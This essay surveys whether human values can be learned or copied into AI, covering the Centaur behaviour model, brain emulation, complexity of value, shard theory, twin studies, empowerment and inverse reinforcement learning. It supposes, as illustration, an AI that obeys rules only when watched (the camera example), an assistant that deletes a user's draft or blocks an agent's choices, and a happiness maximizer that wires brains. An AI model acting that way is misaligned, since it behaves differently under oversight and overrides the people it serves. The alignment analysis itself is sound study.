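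*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) accepts that the proof does establish that, on standard assumptions, a computer can quickly generate some patterns that no such system can learn from examples. A company therefore can't argue that its methods are bound to capture human behaviour because they can learn anything. Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved artificial general intelligence to be inevitable. Even a repaired proof would be of little use for predicting when artificial general intelligence will arrive, because it would describe how the difficulty grows as situations become more complicated without limit, whereas people only deal with situations of limited complexity.

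### Centaur

Whether imitation works is therefore a matter for experiment. The largest attempt so far is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) present in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They collected the results of 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people had made 10,681,650 choices, and rewrote them as text. The experiments included tests of gambling, memory, learning and planning. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the participant had done up to that point. They left the original network unchanged and added adjustable connections equal to 0.15% of its size. The training took about five days on one processor.

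The researchers kept back 10% of the participants for testing. They also tested Centaur on experiments that differed from those in its training data. One replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, and another offered three options instead of the two in the most similar training experiments. The third used logical reasoning questions based on the American law school admission test, after the researchers had left all studies of logical reasoning out of the training data.

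The table converts their results into the probability that each model typically gave to the choice a person actually made. (It is the geometric mean, which punishes confident mistakes heavily.)

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Psychologists' specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three options | 66% | 54% | 38% |
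| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | None available |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers could compare them. No model could score 100%, because people are partly unpredictable, but Centaur's results on unfamiliar experiments vary in strength. Each choice in the magic-carpet task has two options, so guessing would score 50%. The training data had no experiments with exactly three options but did include some with more. If the reasoning questions kept the law test's usual five answers, giving each answer the same probability would have scored 20%, slightly better than Centaur.

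A harder test is to let the model make all the choices itself, because small errors can build up. In a gambling task, Centaur's simulated players earned 54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8 for people. In the spaceship task, some people repeat whatever was rewarded, some plan ahead and others do both. Centaur's simulated players showed the same mixture, so it had reproduced how people vary as well as what they do on average.

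Centaur has also failed in ways that no person would. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and colleagues gave it a test of short-term memory in which people can usually repeat about seven digits. It repeated as many as 256. Centaur had learned from memory experiments without acquiring the memory limit that shapes people's results in them.

### Predicting and explaining

Psychologists disagreed about what Centaur had achieved. Russ Poldrack of Stanford told The New York Times (2025) that it was the first model to do all these tasks "in a way that's just like a human subject". Olivia Guest, who co-wrote the intractability proof, called prediction "a red herring" because Centaur's developers had not used any theory of how people think.

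Guest and van Rooij compare such models to tide tables. Sailors could use the tables to predict the tides long before anyone knew that the moon's gravity caused them, but the tables did not explain the tides. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) criticizes Centaur for lacking a theory, although it praises the collection of experiments as a valuable resource.

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) make this criticism more precise in *Not Even Wrong*. A theory of the mind has to rule things out. No serious theory of memory allows people to remember an event better the longer ago it happened, or to recall long lists of words better than short ones. Centaur's method could reproduce both patterns if they were in the data, so its fit to the real results does little to explain why human memory works as it does.

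Binz and colleagues report a finding that seems to contradict this. In a study where people tried to predict the moves of other people and of an artificial player, Centaur predicted the humans with 64% accuracy but the artificial player with only 35%. However, Centaur was trained on human choices, so its difficulty with other kinds of player may come from its data. Orr and colleagues' point is about the method, which presumably would have learned the artificial player's habits from enough examples.

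Some of Orr and colleagues' other objections are weaker. Centaur's extra training adjusted only the added connections, or about ten numbers for every human choice in its data, and the tests used people whose choices were not in the training data. This weakens their objection that Centaur has about 7,000 adjustable numbers per choice and could therefore easily fit almost anything. They are right that Centaur and the participants did not do quite the same experiments. In one, 463 people had to press a key quickly or hold back, depending on what they saw. Centaur received a written description of each trial, and nobody has tested whether people behave the same way when given the written version.

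A model that predicts well can be very useful even if it explains nothing. Musslick (2025) gives the example of AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts protein shapes without modelling how proteins fold. In Musslick's view, a simulated participant does not need a theory either, but it must reproduce known findings reliably and work in new experiments. Centaur does not yet do this well enough.

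Prediction can also help people find an explanation. Binz and colleagues studied an experiment in which participants chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. A second language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break a tie. The researchers turned this into a formula and looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly but the formula did not. In all of them, participants had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A revised formula, which blended the two considerations instead of switching between them, fitted the choices as well as Centaur did (71.7 against 72.5 on a measure where lower is better). Unlike Centaur, it is short enough for a person to read and criticize. This is one small success with a simple task, but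 it shows that an imitation of human behavior can help with reverse-engineering as well as substitute for it.

### Why the difference matters in new situations

Van Rooij and colleagues use sorting to illustrate how different processes can produce the same behaviour. A computer can sort a list in many ways. A *bubble sort* repeatedly swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order, while a *merge sort* splits the list, sorts the halves and combines them. Both turn any list of ten names into the same alphabetical list. With a million names, the bubble sort needs up to 500 billion comparisons and the merge sort about 20 million, so the bubble sort may take much longer. Someone who had seen only the sorted short lists could not have predicted this difference.

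*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) recommends examining a model's training data before treating human-like results as a sign of a human-like mind.

Copying human conduct without understanding it can produce a machine that follows the wrong rule, which is a more serious danger than a slow program. Suppose two shop assistants have never stolen anything. One is honest, and the other is afraid of the security camera. Their records are identical, so a machine trained on them could learn either "don't steal" or "don't steal on camera". It would pass every test in a shop with a working camera, because the two rules lead to different behaviour only when the camera breaks.

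More testing of the same kind does not solve this. If a machine makes no mistakes in 1,000 randomly chosen situations, its true error rate in situations of that kind is very probably below 0.3%, but that estimate does not apply to situations that the tests could not have included. Knowing how the machine reaches its decisions would help, because someone who found its rule about cameras could predict the theft.

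A theory can also fail in new situations if it is wrong or too narrow. In the three-option gambling task, the psychologists' specialised model included an explicit account of how people explore and learn, but it predicted their choices much less well than Centaur did. Broad training may sometimes be better preparation than a theory, and a language model's training covers far more than any theory in psychology.

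### Copying the brain itself

Scanning a brain would avoid the ambiguity in behaviour by copying the process that produces it. In a 2008 report on whole brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that this would not require understanding the mind. Engineers would need to know how the brain's small parts work and how they are connected, and the copy would then have the original's thoughts and motives. Similarly, someone could copy a book in an unfamiliar language by reproducing every letter.

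*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues) divides brain emulation research into recording the activity of neurons, mapping their connections and building computer models of them. Mapping has made the clearest progress. Researchers preserve a brain, slice it extremely thinly and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a *connectome*, or wiring diagram.

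| Wiring diagram | Year | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans*, whole nervous system | 1986 | 302 |
| Fruit fly larva, whole brain | 2023 | 3,016 |
| Adult female fruit fly, whole brain | 2024 | 139,255 |
| Adult male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | 2025 | 166,691 |
| Human brain, for comparison | None | About 86 billion |

The human brain has about half a million times as many neurons as the male fly in the table. Correcting the map of the female fly's brain took an estimated 33 years of human labour. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain would take about 20 million years, and human neurons are much larger and have more connections. Better software could reduce this enormously, and AI is improving quickly at many kinds of work. The amount of data is also a problem. In 2024 researchers at Harvard and Google published a map of one cubic millimetre of human cortex, which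 held about 57,000 cells and required 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes). A whole brain at that resolution would require more than a million times as much data.

So far, researchers have mapped the connections between individual neurons only in fragments of mammalian brains. In April 2025 the MICrONS project released a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. Before slicing the tissue, the team had recorded the activity of some 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos. Having both the map and the recordings lets researchers check whether a model built from the wiring behaves like the living tissue.

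Computing power is evidently not the only obstacle to copying a brain, since computers can already run far larger brain models than anyone can build from a scan. In November 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese researchers announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, with almost 10 million neurons and 26 billion connections, on the supercomputer Fugaku. They assembled it from general data about mouse brains, so it is not a copy of any particular mouse's brain and would not have any mouse's memories.

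The closest thing to an emulation of a whole adult brain is a model of the fruit fly's. Philip Shiu, a co-author of the emulation report, published it with colleagues in 2024. The model uses the fly's wiring but treats every neuron as the same simple unit, which adds up its inputs and fires when they reach a threshold. When the researchers activated the model's sugar-detecting neurons, activity spread to the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts to feed. The model correctly predicted many of the neurons involved, so wiring alone can reveal a lot about a simple reflex. But the model does not learn, and its neurons don't fire until someone stimulates them.

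### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect and roughly how many contacts they have, but it does not directly show how strong each connection is, how readily each neuron fires or how connections change with experience. It also leaves out most of the chemicals that spread between neurons and alter how whole circuits respond, for example when an animal is hungry or frightened. Standard methods often miss electrical connections, through which current passes directly from one cell to the next.

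The roundworm's wiring has been public since 1986, but by 2025 simulations had reproduced only parts of its behaviour, such as crawling towards food. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues at Princeton stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how others responded, covering over 23,000 pairs of neurons. The signals often travelled differently from how the wiring would suggest, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they are not connected to.

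These omissions are especially serious for anyone who wants to copy human nature. Many of the signals in the hypothalamus, where Byrnes locates much of the brain's innate reward function, are chemicals of this kind. An emulation built from wiring alone might preserve some of a person's knowledge but lose the drives that made the person considerate. Without the right learning rules, it also could not form new memories or be persuaded by an argument.

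Researchers can sometimes fill such gaps without measuring every neuron. In 2024 Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a model of part of the fly's visual system from its wiring, left the neurons' unknown properties adjustable, and trained the model to detect motion. Its neurons came to respond much as the real ones do, in agreement with 26 earlier studies. But the researchers had to know that the circuit detects motion. Nobody can yet specify the job of the circuits behind guilt or loyalty precisely enough to train a model on it, so using this method on them would first require understanding what they do.

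Emulation therefore requires less understanding than reverse-engineering, but it still requires knowing which details of the brain matter. Sandberg and Bostrom hoped that there is some scale, perhaps that of individual neurons and their connections, below which the details make no difference to the mind. If an emulation had to include single molecules, scanning and simulating a human brain would be far harder.

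The great advantage of an accurate emulation over a machine trained on behaviour is that it would have the person's own reasons for acting, so an honest person's copy would stay honest when nobody was watching. It would also have that person's faults. And it could face circumstances that no human has faced, such as running at a thousand times normal speed alongside ten thousand copies of itself. Even people who knew the original well could not be sure how it would react.

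## How much of human values is innate and how simple it is

An emulation of a person would carry over their values without anyone having to list them, but reverse-engineering those values requires finding the parts they develop from. That looks feasible if evolution supplied a few simple parts and learning builds values from them, but it may never be completed if values consist of thousands of separate evolved or cultural details.

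### Complexity and fragility

Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the pessimistic answer, called *complexity of value*, that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning no short program could describe them. Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment, has an entry titled *Complexity of value* that limits the thesis to an AI that must be complete when built and cannot learn more by observing people. The entry starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, including health, knowledge, friendship, adventure and a good reputation, which do not seem to reduce to one another. A little more freedom often makes people a little happier, but a powerful machine that maximized only happiness would get more of it by producing vast numbers of brains set to maximum pleasure, with no freedom at all.

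Even a single value can need a long description. Suppose someone asks an AI for worthwhile happiness, and it proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After more explanation, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person living in a simulation. The user then has to explain that friends should be real, and the AI asks what makes a friendship good. Each answer adds something that the earlier ones did not imply.

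Arbital also uses a counting argument to suggest that no principle will shorten the description. Of all strings of 1,000 bytes, only about one in a trillion trillion has a description of 990 bytes or less. This would be decisive if values resembled a random string, but evolution and learning often produce regular results. A table of planetary positions also looks complicated to anyone who doesn't know the law of gravity. Frankena's list is better evidence, because philosophers have tried for centuries to reduce the goods on it to pleasure or some other single good without reaching agreement.

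Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* attributes the variety of human values to how evolution works. Evolution favours genes that spread, but nobody had an explicit concept of genetic fitness before the 20th century. People instead have many separate desires that helped their ancestors reproduce, which is why they enjoy sex even when they use a condom.

*Fragility of value* is the further thesis that leaving out even a small part of human values could ruin the result. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky describes a mind that has almost all human values but never gets bored, so it might find one excellent experience and repeat it forever. Another mind might want the feeling of having helped a friend, without caring whether it had helped anyone. Alignment Forum's *Complexity of value* compares this to dialling a phone number, where getting nine out of ten digits right does not reach someone 90% similar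 to the friend being called.

### What genes can specify

The psychologists Steven Pinker and Gary Marcus have defended the evolved-modules view, which holds that genes supply much of the mind's detail, including many specialised innate programs, such as those for language and for understanding social relations. Evolutionary psychologists have proposed others for recognising relatives, detecting cheats and choosing mates. If this view is right, reverse-engineering human values would require working out a long list of mechanisms, though each would be much the same in everyone. In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, Byrnes calls this view an excellent starting point for the hypothalamus and brainstem but not for the cortex, where he expects general learning.

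The AI researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argued in 2022 that genes cannot directly specify reactions to abstract concepts. Their argument extends the symbol grounding problem that Byrnes illustrates with Rita's insult. An engineer who wants an AI to value trees cannot write code in advance that finds the concept of a tree in its network, because nobody knows where training will put it. Genes cannot connect the concept of death to fear for the same reason. Turner calls this *information inaccessibility*, and thinks it also rules out innate circuits that detect when someone is thinking about cheating on a partner or about their own family. Genes can, however, link a reaction to signals from the eye, because those signals arrive at predictable places.

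Turner thinks it unlikely that the concept of a person always forms in roughly the same part of the brain, where an innate circuit could find it. Turner argues that people born blind develop very differently organised brains, so a circuit that checked the usual place would fail in them, yet they care about others too. Turner first put the chance of such a mechanism below 4%, raised it to 8% after talking with a colleague, and later lowered it to 3%.

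Critics replied that evolution has solved the problem indirectly many times. A crude innate detector can train a learned one, as when a gosling learns to recognise its mother. Older systems that regulate the body can also send signals such as hunger, and the brain can learn what satisfies them. So Turner's argument makes it unlikely that genes specify the wiring for the fear of death, but genes might still produce that fear reliably.

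Turner and Pope's own account of where values come from, *shard theory*, assumes that most of the brain's circuits start out nearly random, and that people learn by predicting what will happen and by reinforcement. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, where Turner worked, gives an example. When someone sees a friend smile, their brain produces a reward and strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to tell a joke. After many such events, the person has a friendship "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in situations involving friends. According to the theory, a person's values are a large collection of these shards.

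*Inner alignment failure is the only process in the known universe* uses this theory to question whether human values are fragile. If values result from bargaining between fairly simple circuits, their exact strengths may not matter much. Someone whose brain swapped its reward for scuttling spiders with its reward for small fluffy animals would have odd tastes, but could probably get along with everyone else.

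A toy calculation helps compare this with Yudkowsky's examples. Suppose an AI divides 10 units of resources among ten goods, such as friendship and novelty, in amounts x₁ to x₁₀. If every good is essential, the total value might be x₁ × x₂ × … × x₁₀. If the goods can replace one another, it might be √x₁ + √x₂ + … + √x₁₀. In both cases, the value is highest when the AI provides one unit of each good. The table shows how much of that maximum people get when the AI follows a mistaken formula.

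| The AI's mistake | Every good is essential | Goods can replace one another |
|---|---|---|
| It gives one good twice its proper weight | 77% | 96% |
| It leaves one good out | 0% | 95% |

Giving values the wrong weights does limited damage here, while leaving a value out is catastrophic only if that value is essential. The spider example changes the weights and Yudkowsky's examples leave a value out, so both sides could be right. Conscious experience looks essential, since nobody would enjoy the other goods without it, but it is much less clear whether adventure is essential.

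### What twin studies show

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, replied in October 2022 that shard theory comes close to treating the mind as a blank slate. His evidence is the *heritability* of values, which is the share of the differences between people in a population that goes with differences in their genes. Researchers often estimate it by comparing identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. The simplest formula is

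heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

If identical twins' political views correlated at 0.6 and fraternal twins' at 0.4, heritability would be 40%. This estimate assumes that identical twins' surroundings are no more similar than fraternal twins'.

Miller cites a 2015 review of 2,748 publications, covering over 14 million pairs of twins, that found an average heritability of 49% across all traits. Growing up in the same family typically had a negligible effect. Heritability is about 40% for political values and for the main personality traits, and studies have also found genetic influences on religious belief, attitudes to dishonesty and vegetarianism. The heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. Miller argues that genetic influence should instead fade as experience accumulates if genes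 supplied only a few simple rewards at birth.

Pope answered that shard theory is about how genes influence values, not how much, and that he would have guessed about 50%. Byrnes, who also finds twin studies convincing, expects heritability to rise with age. A child whose innate rewards make authoritarian ideas attractive may never hear such ideas at home, but will probably come across them as an adult. Over time, people with similar drives adopt similar beliefs and ways of life.

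Heritability is also a poor measure of how much is innate. Genes give almost everyone two legs, and people with fewer have mostly lost them to accidents or illness, so the heritability of the number of legs is close to zero. Twin studies usually compare people within one culture, so they provide little evidence about values that everyone learns from that culture. Genes also affect behaviour that is far too recent to have its own evolved program. Miller's examples include voting and investment decisions, and he co-wrote a 2012 twin study of talking and texting on mobile phones. Genes presumably influence texting through something more general, such as sociability.

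The twin studies count against any theory in which everyone starts with identical drives, but they do not show that the genome contains political or religious values in any detail.

### Curiosity and control

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, thinks the innate part of human values is very simple. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, he derives most human motives from curiosity and from *empowerment*, a drive for control over one's surroundings. Money and health give people more options, and high status gives them influence over others. Curiosity helps people find out what they can control. His main exceptions are sexual attraction and a group of motives that includes empathy, love and altruism.

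Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, gave empowerment a mathematical definition. In simplified form it is

empowerment = the maximum of I(A; S)

where A is what the agent does, S is what its sensors register afterwards, and I is the amount of information, in bits, that A carries about S. The maximum is over all the ways in which the agent could choose its actions. If actions have certain results, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results. A mouse that can stay put or step to any of four neighbouring squares has five possible results and an empowerment of 2.3 bits. In a corner it has three and 1.6 bits, and in a trap it has one and 0 bits.

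Programs that follow approximations of this rule move to the centres of rooms, pick up keys and avoid predators, without any specific reward for these behaviours. But Modirshanechi (2025) describes a family of measures of control, some of which give more weight to states that an agent can certainly reach and others to states that it might reach. A savings account scores better on the first kind and a lottery ticket on the second, so even a general drive for control would need evolution to specify which kind of control to pursue.

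Cannell concludes that a safe AI would not need a detailed model of human values, because it could empower people instead. He cites an experiment by Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues, in which an artificial assistant tried to keep another agent's options open without knowing its goal. The assistant opened a door for the other agent and moved out of its way. But when the assistant planned only a few steps ahead, it blocked the agent from entering a tunnel where the agent would have fewer options, even though the reward was at the end. People also give up options for things they want, such as having children, and an assistant that aimed only to preserve their options might try to stop them.

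Byrnes objects that infants cannot work out which actions will give them control later in life, and adults often don't either. A reputation for revenge may protect people, but vengeful people act out of anger, usually without thinking of their reputation. Byrnes therefore believes that humans have a set of separate drives, such as the fear of heights, which together roughly approximate a drive for empowerment. Calling them all empowerment does not explain how any of them works, and the approximation may fail in new environments.

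Cannell replies that infants do not need to plan. A general learning signal teaches them to control their limbs, and the same signal teaches them to influence what their parents think, because their parents' beliefs strongly affect what happens to them. Every child would then learn to desire status early. Byrnes strongly believes that part of this desire is innate.

They also disagree about landscapes. In some studies, young children from different countries preferred pictures of savannas with trees, the kind of place where much of human evolution happened. Byrnes finds an innate preference plausible, because an animal in the wrong habitat may die before it can learn from the mistake. He thinks the brainstem runs a check on what the eyes see, but one far too crude to recognise a tree. The brain's innate face detector seems to be similarly crude, since it responds to three dark blobs in a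 rough triangle. Cannell thinks people like scenes that promise new information. When Byrnes asked why anyone would still enjoy a river view after three years, Cannell said the light and weather keep changing. Neither theory makes sharp predictions about the pictures people hang on their walls, so they made no further progress on the question.

Byrnes and Cannell disagree less in practice than this suggests. Byrnes estimated that a full description of the human reward function would take thousands of lines of simplified code, and Cannell thought that sounded reasonable. Cannell's exceptions, love and altruism, also matter more than his title implies, because they are the parts of human nature that Byrnes most wants to copy. A simple explanation of ambition and curiosity would leave most of that work undone.

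### From rewards to values

A short list of rewards can still lead to a long list of values, as Sotala (2016) explains in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*. In reinforcement learning, a reward scores what is happening now, while a *value function* estimates how much reward will follow from a situation. Sotala proposes that human values are mental representations that encode the brain's value function. In this account, people form concepts that group situations in which they have received rewards, and the concepts come to feel good or bad.

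Value spreads backwards from a reward to whatever tends to lead to it. If dinner with a friend brings a reward of 10, and the brain discounts rewards by 10% for each step into the future, then an invitation one step earlier is worth 9, and meeting the friend in the street one step before that is worth 8.1. Bad feelings spread the same way. Someone afraid of snakes may come to dread zoos, and then any conversation that might end in an invitation to one.

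The definition explains some things that a list of preferences does not. Rats normally dislike very salty water but enjoy it when their bodies lack salt, as one would expect if the brain recalculates values when the body's needs change. The definition also helps with unfamiliar cases. American law gave landowners all the space above their land until the aeroplane made that rule unworkable. A machine that had learned only that landowners wanted the rule could not have adapted it, but one that had learned what they valued about owning land might have detected that distant aircraft hardly affected what they valued.

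Sotala admits that the definition is not yet specific enough to make new predictions and does not fully explain inner conflict. It focuses on what people like, although people can crave things they do not enjoy. If the definition is broadly right, researchers could find every innate reward and still not know anyone's values, because values also depend on a person's experiences.

*Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) goes further and argues that values are primarily concepts people learn through language, which innate rewards help connect to behaviour. The essay describes itself as speculative and almost certainly wrong in many respects. If the main idea is right, most of the detail of human values is in culture rather than genes, and studying what people say would reveal more of it than studying how the hypothalamus works.

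### A definition from evolutionary psychology

In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* (late 2025), Roger Dearnaley proposes defining human values as the evolved adaptations that shape which outcomes humans prefer. These include a liking for flowers and seashores, as well as the compromises that let people live in groups, such as a sense of fairness. An AI that already wanted to learn human values would use this definition to know what to study. Dearnaley intends it to replace Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition*, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. He deliberately leaves aside whether evolved values are morally right.

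The definition leaves many choices open. Killing everyone clearly violates evolved moral intuitions, but those intuitions do not determine how to balance individual freedom against the needs of the group. Dearnaley expects societies to settle such questions differently, depending on their circumstances.

Dearnaley also admits that evolutionary psychology is nowhere near mature enough to describe human values accurately, and that much of it consists of plausible stories that are hard to test. People and AI systems would have to more or less complete the science. The definition also doesn't tell an AI what to do when an evolved taste, such as the love of sugar, no longer serves people well. He falls back on something like coherent extrapolated volition in those cases, so his proposal still needs the idea it was supposed to replace.

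A commenter objected that the definition would favour tribalism. Humans evolved to care about their own group, and the belief that everyone counts is a late and unusual development. Dearnaley argues that fairness applies to all members of a society, and that worldwide trade has made humanity one society. This extension of the instinct is attractive, but it does not follow from evolution. Someone with the same instincts could decide that foreigners are outside the society, as people often have.

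### Fitting values into the genome

Dearnaley finds the size of the genome encouraging, writing that one description of human values fits into about 4 gigabytes. The true figure is about 775 megabytes. A human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, and each is one of four kinds, which takes two bits to record, for a total of 6.2 billion bits. Counting the copies from both parents would double this, although the two are nearly identical.

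The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. Recording just one bit about each would take 12.5 terabytes, about 16,000 times the capacity of the genome, so genes cannot specify them one by one. But genes can produce a large structure if it follows a regular pattern, just as a short program can print a billion digits of pi. The genome's small size therefore does not show that most of the brain's structure is learned.

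The limit is also too high to show much about how simple values are. As plain text, 775 megabytes would hold about 130 million English words. Arbital illustrates complex values with a definition 1,000 bytes long, and the genome could hold 775,000 of those. So Yudkowsky could be right that values are complex even if they were all innate. Byrnes's estimate for the reward function is much more encouraging, since 5,000 lines of 40 characters would take only 200 kilobytes. But neither figure includes what people learn. The 100 million words that a child may hear by age 13 would take about 600 megabytes, nearly as much as the genome.

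Even if the genome's description of human values is short, people may not be able to read it. No stretch of DNA describes loyalty, because genes only control which proteins cells make and when. A brain and body grow as a result, and the child then spends years among other people. Thousands of genetic variants may each have a tiny effect on one trait, and each variant may affect many traits. Working out from the genome alone what insults a person would require simulating all this growth, along with a family to raise the child and a language for the child to learn.

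Even basic perception may depend on surroundings. Marshall Segall and colleagues reported in 1966 that American students misjudged the lengths of two lines with arrowheads at their ends by about a fifth, while San foragers in the Kalahari judged them correctly. Segall's team suggested that growing up among square-cornered buildings causes the illusion, though other researchers dispute this.

Arbital gives an extreme example of a short but useless description. A tiny program might specify human values by replaying evolution until it had produced a hundred billion intelligent species, then picking one that resembled humanity. Running it would take an impossible amount of computing power and would create and destroy enormous numbers of minds. Kolmogorov complexity measures only a program's length, not how long it takes to run or whether anyone can understand it.

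### Findings that would separate the views

Some well-known evidence fits several of these theories. Innate moral programs would explain Curry's finding that societies almost always approve of cooperation, but so would every society having to solve the same problems of living together and learning similar solutions. Better tests would look for motives that appear without the relevant experience, or that fail to appear when a theory predicts them.

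| View | Main innate ingredients | A finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved modules | Many specialised programs | Basic social motives differ greatly between people with very different early experience |
| Shard theory | Simple rewards and general learning | An innate circuit responds to an abstract concept without help from a simpler signal |
| Curiosity and control | Two general drives, plus sex and empathy | The brain has a separate innate circuit for status or revenge |
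| Values learned mainly through language | Basic rewards | People who grow up with little language develop the same detailed values as everyone else |

Status would be a good test of Cannell's view. Researchers could give artificial agents only curiosity and a drive for control, put them in a simulated society, and see whether they came to want admiration. If they did, the researchers could make admiration useless. Agents that had wanted it only for control should gradually lose interest, while an innate drive should persist. If people still wanted to impress strangers after long experience of gaining nothing by it, that would support Byrnes, though not conclusively, because on Sotala's account a learned value can outlast the reward that created it.

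Maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem could show how many innate drives there are. If researchers stopped finding new circuits for human social behaviour after a few dozen, copying them would be a large but finite project. If they kept finding more, and the circuits interacted in complicated ways, the evolved-modules view would look stronger.

People who lack a particular drive provide some evidence about how fragile human values are. Many people with psychopathic traits feel little sympathy but still enjoy company, novelty and success. Lacking one drive evidently does not destroy all of a person's values, though it can make them treat others much worse. Other people can also resist them, while a powerful machine that lacked sympathy might not face that limit.

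## Whether values can be learned from behaviour and text alone

An observer who knows nothing about the hypothalamus can still guess that someone who takes an umbrella whenever it rains wants to stay dry. A machine might learn human values in the same way, by watching what people do and reading what they write. Its builders would not have to find out which values are innate or how many there are.

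### Working backwards from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and produces behaviour. The machine can then pursue the inferred reward by its own methods, which is more useful than copying when it has to outperform the person it learned from or work somewhere new. A robot that copied a cyclist's route would be stuck if a road closed, but one that had inferred the cyclist's wish to avoid traffic could find another quiet road.

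The inference needs some assumption about how people choose. A common one is *noisy rationality*, which holds that people usually choose the better option but sometimes slip. In mathematical form, the probability that a person in situation s takes action a is

P(a | s) = e^(Q(s, a)) / (the sum of e^(Q(s, b)) over every available action b)

where Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking that action and then acting as well as possible. Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee on 73 mornings out of 100. The formula implies that tea is worth about 1 unit of reward more than coffee to that person. At 99 mornings out of 100, the difference would be about 4.6 units.

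People also make systematic errors. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. A machine that assumed noisy rationality might conclude that the student wanted to lose sleep and miss the deadline. If it assumed instead that the student overvalues immediate rewards, it might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again. The right explanation is the *planning fallacy*, people's tendency to underestimate how long a task will take.

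### One set of acts, three explanations

Psychologists know about the planning fallacy, so programmers could tell the machine about it. It would be more convenient if the machine could work out from behaviour alone both what people want and what errors they make. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this is impossible without further assumptions.

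They describe a person as a pair. The reward function, R, represents what the person wants. The *planner*, p, turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's rationality and biases. Together they produce the person's behaviour, π:

p(R) = π

The machine observes only π, the person's policy. Armstrong and Mindermann even assume it has the complete policy, which specifies what the person would do in every possible situation, so further observation would add no information.

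Suppose Ana takes an umbrella when it rains and leaves it at home when it is dry. Each of the following pairs predicts exactly this behaviour.

| Explanation | Reward for taking or leaving it in rain | Reward for taking or leaving it when dry | How Ana chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 or 0 | 0 or 1 | Picks the higher reward |
| Anti-rational, with opposite wants | −1 or 0 | 0 or −1 | Picks the lower reward |
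| No wants | 0 or 0 | 0 or 0 | Follows a fixed habit, whatever the rewards |

An assistant that accepted the first explanation would hand Ana the umbrella on a wet morning. One that accepted the second would hide it, believing that Ana wants to get soaked but always does the opposite of what would achieve this. The third gives an assistant no reason to do either. Watching Ana for another year would not help it choose between the explanations. If she left the umbrella at home in high winds, for example, each explanation could include that with one more entry in the table.

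More generally, any reward function fits any behaviour, because some possible planner ignores the reward and simply outputs the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial. They compare the result to Hume's point about facts and values, since what a person does never implies what would be good for that person without an added assumption.

### Why simplicity does not help

Many theories fit any set of data, and scientists often deal with this by preferring the simplest. The idea that Ana wants to get wet and fails every time certainly sounds more complicated than the idea that she wants to stay dry. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a general preference for simplicity does not pick out the true explanation. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, and their argument runs as follows:

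1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function that fit a person can work out the person's behaviour by applying one to the other. No fitting pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour.
2. The "no wants" explanation consists of that description and a few extra instructions, so it is close to the minimum length. So is an explanation on which the person wants to do exactly what they do, mistakes included.
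3. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function takes only a few more instructions. The opposite of the true explanation is therefore about as simple as the true one.
4. The true explanation is probably a good deal longer than the minimum, because it has to contain information about which acts are mistakes and how large they are.

Suppose the shortest description of someone's behaviour takes 1,000,000 bits and the extra instructions take 100. The "no wants" explanation then takes at most 1,000,100 bits, and no explanation can take fewer than 999,900. The true explanation might take 1,050,000.

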